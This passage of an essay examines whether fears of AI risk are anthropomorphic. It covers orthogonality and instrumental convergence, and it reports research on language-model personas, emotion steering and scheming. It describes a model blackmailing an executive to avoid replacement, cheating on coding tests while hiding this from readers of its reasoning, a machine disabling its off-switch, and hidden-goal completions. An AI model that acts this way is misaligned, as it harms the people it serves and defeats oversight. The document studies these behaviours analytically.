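Other critics turned the charge of anthropomorphism against those who feared AI. In a 2015 essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that stories of AI disaster project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. He wrote that being clever is not the same as wanting something, and he attributed the urge to conquer to natural selection in humans. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador agreed in *Don't Fear the Terminator*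 (2019). They thought people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two were connected in human evolution. Since AI did not evolve that way, they saw no reason for it to have the drive unless somebody built it in.

Yudkowsky had used much the same argument in 2001 to dismiss AI rebellion, and Pinker's distinction between being clever and wanting something is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky had even made the same charge against people who worried about AI. He observed that when they imagined an AI developing a dangerous goal, it was typically the pursuit of power for its own sake, at the expense of the AI's supposed purpose. He considered this a human failing. He concluded that the existing speculations were bad, but he did not rule out that a dangerous goal could emerge.

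The charge is fair against anyone who expects an AI to conquer us out of pride or ambition. It doesn't apply to the claim that an AI would be indifferent to us, because an AI could take resources without wanting to dominate anyone. Dominance requires some agents to submit to others, and an AI that took the Earth apart for its materials would have no subjects. Yudkowsky had distinguished this kind of physical power from the social power of a dictator.

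The reservoir machine shows how little psychology the argument requires. Suppose that the reservoir has a 99 per cent chance of being full tomorrow if the machine is on and a 50 per cent chance if it is off, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer will switch it off tonight. If the machine does nothing, the chance of a full reservoir is:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.941

If the machine disables the switch, the chance rises to 0.99. A machine that always chooses the action most likely to keep the reservoir full will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no desire to control the engineer. Bostrom disliked the term "AI drives", which the researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for such tendencies, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns,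 although most have good reasons to do so.

### The single-minded maximiser

This calculation also assumes that the machine is designed to care about only one thing and will do anything for a slightly better chance of achieving it. Suppose its designers had subtracted 0.1 from the score of any plan that interfered with the switch. Disabling the switch would then score 0.89, less than the 0.941 for doing nothing, and the machine would leave the switch alone. A critic can therefore object that the single-minded maximiser, like the resentful robot, is a guess about what people will build. Assuming that every AI will be like this may be mechanomorphism, which here means imagining a golem in the machine instead of a human.

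Defenders of the indifference claim can reply that the penalty leaves a similar problem, because the machine has to recognise interference and may learn a different rule from the one its designers intended. If the rule covered only touching the switch, the machine could still lock the engineer out of the control room. This is the tank problem again, which is serious for any rule that designers have to get right in advance. It is less serious for a machine that keeps learning what people object to and asks them when it is unsure, provided that it continues to do so when it no longer has to.

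The argument also depends on the kind of goal the AI has. An AI that had permanently finished its task would have no further reason to protect itself. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that such an AI might stop, but might also fix on a leftover subgoal or act at random.

Other sceptics doubt that a general AI would have such a neat set of goals. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, report the view that intelligence is a messy collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks, and the objection that utility functions, which assign a score to every outcome, are too narrow to lead to general AI. They reply that a machine which had mastered all our rules of thumb would still be clearly dangerous. That may be true, but it concerns only the machine's abilities. Without a further claim about what the machine would do with them, the reply risks the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Their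 survey is also not neutral, since it classifies sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

### What Caplan accepted

In March 2016, Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked which of them the economist Bryan Caplan denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis. The second was instrumental convergence, which he illustrated with a *paperclip maximiser*, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI would not hate you, but it would make fewer paperclips if it left you alive. The third was that AIs might become much more capable than humans, perhaps very quickly. The fourth was that these three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

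Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He also accepted the whole statement about convergence, including the prediction that a paperclip maximiser would hide its real thoughts until it was almost certain to win. But he saw no reason to expect such large or rapid gains in ability, and said he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion required the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found this plausible, but only because governments would make such AIs on purpose, and he found that prospect no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

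Caplan was right that the argument needs a stronger premise. Orthogonality shows that a superintelligence could be indifferent to us, but not how likely this is. But accepting convergence made his own answer harder to defend. A reader called John commented that convergence seems to imply that people could easily make a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government. Another reader, Swami, pointed out that humans are nice to members of their own group partly because they depend on one another, and that an AI that did not depend on us would lack this reason to be nice.

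Yudkowsky replied by asking Caplan why he was not worried. He asked whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it were more intelligent than us, that maximisers would never become much more intelligent than humans, or that nobody would build one unless a government wanted to. Caplan's post suggests that he would have said yes to the last two. His doubts about AI's abilities look much weaker now, because in the following decade AI systems came to hold fluent conversations, write software and drive cars. His case now depends much more on whether people might build something like a maximiser by accident.

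Some readers doubted that an indifferent AI would bother with us. A commenter, mjgeddes, quoted the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another and compared this to humans not having exterminated the ants. mjgeddes added that an AI might find it more efficient to move into space than to fight us for the Earth. If these arguments are right, *c* is higher, or *g* lower, in the inequality than Yudkowsky supposed. Another reader, Mark Bahner, replied that humans might be the only threat on Earth to such AIs, which would give them a reason to remove us that we don't have for removing ants. An AI that went into space might also come back for the Earth later, if more material would always help it achieve its goal.

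The same commenter, mjgeddes, gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50 per cent chance of being true and multiplied them:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

He concluded that we have "probably got nothing to worry about". But a 6 per cent chance of a superintelligence destroying the world is a good reason to worry. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if each is the probability of a statement given that the earlier ones are true, and someone who accepted the first three might well put the fourth above 50 per cent.

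### Evidence that would settle it

Pinker and Yudkowsky could agree completely about anthropomorphism and still disagree about the danger. To settle that disagreement, we would need to know whether the AIs people actually build have goals that more resources would always help them achieve, and how much weight those AIs give to people their instructions do not mention.

Researchers can test both in present models. To test for resource-seeking, they could give an AI a limited task and access to spare money or computing power. If it took only what the task required, it would not be behaving like the maximiser in the argument. If it regularly took more for a negligible gain, that would be evidence that instrumental convergence applies to real systems. To test whether it cares about people, they could give it a task it could do faster by harming a bystander, as the traffic controller could by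 running over pedestrians.

Bad results would be more informative than good ones because, on Yudkowsky's argument, an indifferent AI may behave well while it is weak, since it has little to gain from taking resources that people can take back. Good behaviour would be much stronger evidence if it persisted as AIs became more capable, including when they had reason to think nobody could stop them.

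## Whether the diagnosis holds for language models trained on human writing

Today's leading AIs are *language models*, programs that learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that a motive as complex as revenge would not appear in a program unless somebody put it there, because it took natural selection to produce it in us. Nobody has written revenge into a language model's code, but a model could pick it up from the text it learns to predict, because people have been writing about revenge for thousands of years.

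Yudkowsky considered something like this in a footnote to the story of the punched AI. He called it "a genuine possibility" that a fairly stupid AI would retrieve the answer "punch back" from its memories of human literature, but he did not expect it to do so reliably. He thought an AI with so little sense of context might instead try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more. An AI starting from a blank slate, in his view, would probably need greater-than-human intelligence to punch back for the right reasons.

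Yudkowsky saw copying as something a stupid machine would do badly, but a commenter in a 2010 online discussion argued that highly intelligent machines would be humanlike too. The commenter was replying to someone who had blamed anthropomorphic bias for making it easy to imagine an AI that hates us, but not one that takes the world apart because its goals leave us out. The commenter thought the humanlike AI was far more probable, because an AI would have to understand human language to become very intelligent, and this would require humanlike ways of thinking. A humanlike AI would also be more useful and easier to build, perhaps by loosely copying the brain. Anthropomorphic bias might therefore be "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The commenter added that an AI could think like a human without having human emotions or craving status.

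The guess about brains was mostly wrong, since language models work very differently from brains. The guess about language was good, but it leaves open whether a particular model does what a person would do in its place, whether it does so for the same reasons, and whether it would still do so after much more training. For example, the AI in Yudkowsky's footnote might punch back as a person would, but only because it had read that people do, and it might cry the next time.

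### A character learned from text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that people who talk to an AI assistant are in effect talking to a character in a story. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the idea to several earlier writers.

A language model first learns to continue documents of every kind. In a story that Marks and colleagues use as an example, David's former colleague Linda asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate *personas*. In a second stage, *post-training*, developers reward the answers they like in conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to the theory, post-training mostly determines what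 sort of character the Assistant is, drawing on the personas the model has already learned.

This would explain some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the model was learning to write the same code.

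The theory treats training as evidence about a stranger's character. Suppose that one character in a hundred is malicious, that a malicious programmer would slip a security hole into a piece of code half the time, and that a well-meaning one would do so by accident once in 200 times. After one insecure answer, the probability that the character is malicious is:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.50

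The probability has risen from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have supplied it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support treating post-training purely as updating of this kind. Still, anyone who asked what sort of person would write insecure code without being asked might have predicted the result.

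Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. According to Anthropic's short introduction *The persona selection model*, assistants seem human partly because developers train them to be conversational and warm. This fits the 2001 argument, since developers built the trait in, but the claim about wearing a blazer is much harder to explain that way.

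Models also learn from stories about AIs. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from familiar stories about AI takeover. The paperclip maximiser was supposed to illustrate a mind with no human motives, but it is now a character that language models can play. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and others (2026), in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Yudkowsky blamed films about hostile robots for misleading the public, and such stories may also have influenced how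 the models behave.

The theory even allows for a resentful AI. Marks and colleagues suggest that if the Assistant saw itself as a conscious being whom people had forced to do menial work, the model might portray it as bearing a grudge, and it might sabotage its developer in revenge. They have not observed this. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 does not express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. Because of the risk, they recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

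Yudkowsky challenged people who predicted a resentful AI to say where the resentment would come from. In a language model, it could come from the human writing the model was trained on. Such training also affects the claim that an AI would give our welfare no weight unless somebody arranged otherwise. An AI that learns its character from human writing might give our welfare positive weight, as a kind person would, or negative weight.

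### Representations of emotion

A model that writes angry sentences might only be repeating phrases, so Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns tied to emotions in the model's internal activity. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded the activity inside its network, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional text. This gave them a distinctive pattern of activity, or *vector*, for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

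To check that the patterns tracked more than emotional vocabulary, the researchers wrote a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. The model had learned a good deal about when human reactions are appropriate, unlike Yudkowsky's stupid AI, which would have copied them without that knowledge.

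Sofroniew and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model was working, which they call *steering*. In one experiment, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers measured how often the model blackmailed the executive.

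| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

They used an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

In another experiment, the model had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered most strongly away from "desperate", and about 70 per cent when steered most strongly towards it. When steered towards "desperate", it sometimes cheated in calm, methodical prose, so someone reading its reasoning would not have noticed anything wrong.

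Steering also changed which activities the model said it would prefer. The researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and rated each activity with the Elo system used in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously chosen half the time would then be chosen 77 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered the rating by 303 points, which would reduce an even chance of being chosen to 15 per cent.

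These experiments make it hard to dismiss the emotional language as decoration, because when the researchers changed something inside the model, its decisions changed. Most of the changes also matched what human psychology would predict. For example, moderate anger made the model blackmail more often, while extreme anger led it to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage, as a furious person might.

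But the patterns differ from human emotions in ways that bear on whether the model acts for human reasons. The model has no body, and it uses the same patterns for the user and for fictional characters as for the Assistant. The researchers also did not find a lasting mood, like the sadness a person still feels while reading a cheerful sentence after terrible news. The patterns follow whatever emotion matters most to the current text.

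Resentment has to last. A language model can look back at an earlier insult in the conversation and produce the appropriate reaction again each time it replies. If somebody deleted the insult and the model had no other record of it, the resentment would presumably disappear too.

Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not show whether the model feels anything. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, compares the patterns to the anxiety that makes a student study for an exam, since both influence decisions made while working on a problem. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

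Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), calls anthropomorphic reasoning "essential" for understanding how these models behave. Such reasoning is a good source of hypotheses, but several guesses a person might have made about the blackmail experiment would have been wrong. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, and making the model less nervous increased it. The researchers learned this by measuring, which is what Jaynes thought people should do with ideas they get from their imaginations.

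### Human words without human causes

Descartes thought that using words appropriately in any circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. This test was reasonable while only people could pass it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind humanlike language without enough evidence, much as people see faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer.

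*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak the evidence from words can be. The researchers examined 2,000 of ChatGPT's responses, along with several older models' answers to 100 specially written prompts, and identified 17 kinds of humanlike behaviour. When asked directly about their inner states, the models often denied having feelings, so the researchers also asked indirectly or assigned a role, such as a child seeing the perfect gift on Christmas morning. If a model denies having feelings when asked and describes joy on request, neither answer is much evidence of whether it has them. The researchers also interpreted the responses generously, counting the phrase "I see", for example, as a reference to having a body.

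Anthropomorphism may mislead scientists too. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticize research on AI *scheming* as anthropomorphic. An AI schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers do not want. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange, and he may simply have learned that making a lot of signs brought the treat sooner.

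Summerfield and colleagues complain that scheming researchers likewise rely on anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory of what counts as scheming, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, a model gave wrong answers about dangerous subjects after researchers told it to, which might show only that models follow instructions.

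They also suggest that some results sound frightening mainly because of the story around them. Suppose a model is told both to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut itself down. If it sometimes carries on, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. But a model told to recommend one dessert, and given information that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anybody.

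Summerfield and colleagues mainly argue that it is a fallacy to say a model "pretends" or "understands that it is scheming" when a simpler explanation would do. They do not claim that AIs will never scheme, and even give a reason to expect it, because the training data contains plenty of human schemes for a model to imitate.

They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. We can learn little from the performance about what the actor wants or how he will behave offstage. Marks and colleagues use a similar comparison to defend anthropomorphic reasoning, because users deal with the character, whatever may be true of the actor. Both points seem right to a degree. A model playing a blackmailer will send a real threat if it is connected to a real mailbox. But when a script makes blackmail the obvious next scene, we can't infer from the result how often the model would resort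 to blackmail in an ordinary office.

Sofroniew and colleagues avoided some of these faults by comparing blackmail rates with and without steering instead of relying on a striking transcript. However, they based their experiment on the blackmail scenario that Summerfield and colleagues had criticised. The scenario's designers admitted that they had put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what makes blackmail more or less likely in that scenario, but not of how common it would be elsewhere.

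### Yudkowsky and Soares on both errors

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares (2025) returned to the diagnosis in online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They now warn against mechanomorphism as well as anthropomorphism, and reject arguments that rely on either, even when they agree with the conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of mechanomorphism is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, since a machine would always be a tool. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and the next year it won their match. Kasparov had expected a machine to play like a human without inspiration, but Deep Blue, which had no passion for chess, found its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions. They conclude that anthropomorphism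 and mechanomorphism both come from assuming that a mind has to be humanlike to work at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a forecast in which AIs take offence at working hard without pay and turn on humanity in revenge. They call this anthropomorphic because it is invalid to assume "without further argument" that an AI has human emotions. Marks and colleagues take almost the same possibility seriously, but they give a further argument, that the model learned to play its character from human writing. That argument may turn out to be wrong, but it avoids the fallacy Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

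In another forecast, AIs carry out a task until they wipe us out, never realising that we wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mechanomorphic. They think an AI that predicts the world well will know exactly what its operators meant, and they worry that it won't care. One transcript from the blackmail experiment fits this distinction between knowing and caring fairly well. When steered away from "calm", the model called its own plan blackmail and went ahead anyway. But it may have cared a little about the executive and more about its own survival, and a transcript can't show whether it did or was completely indifferent.

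Yudkowsky and Soares still expect that an AI will be indifferent to us and kill us as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. Their warning against both errors does not establish this. They tell readers to look at how an AI is made and how it behaves, and a language model is made partly from the human writing it learned from. Deep Blue could win without human feelings because its designers gave it another way to choose moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to choose partly by using concepts it learned from people. Anyone who expects its successors to be indifferent needs a reason to think that training will weaken those concepts or make them irrelevant.

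### What further training might change

Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind the Assistant. In one, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, which it could drop to pursue its own goals. In another, the network is more like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals. They are unsure which view is closest to the truth.

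An intermediate possibility is that training teaches the network when to switch characters. Suppose developers reward a model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a knowledgeable character, Alice, who lies about the Olympics. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, and Alice would never have to lie. The system as a whole would be deceiving its users, but someone who examined each character for dishonesty would find none.

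Some evidence suggests that post-training changes more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide the model's next task, either an easy problem about dice (heads) or helping to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Because the model was writing the user's words, the Assistant's preferences had either affected how it wrote another character or become preferences of the network itself.

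Post-training does not necessarily make a model less humanlike. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about possibly being retired by Anthropic. Before post-training, the model answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. Afterwards, it said that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" emotional pattern was much stronger. The emotional patterns before and after post-training were otherwise fairly similar, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on challenging ones.

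Marks and colleagues give a good reason to expect the human traits to last. A model that can already simulate people with goals has most of what it needs to play an assistant, so training will tend to adapt this machinery rather than build something new, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But they also give a reason for doubt, which is that AIs have reached superhuman skill at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without any human games to imitate. Training can therefore produce a capable, goal-directed system that is not playing a character. This has more opportunity to happen in a language model the more post-training developers do, especially if they train it for work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

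Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that the theory became a worse guide to how assistants behaved. They think it could remain useful or become much less so. Researchers could keep checking by predicting what a person would do in a new situation and testing whether each generation of models fits the prediction as well as the last. If the fit got worse, Yudkowsky's warning would apply better to future AIs than to the ones people know. It would also be harder to heed, because people would have spent years with AIs that behaved much like humans.
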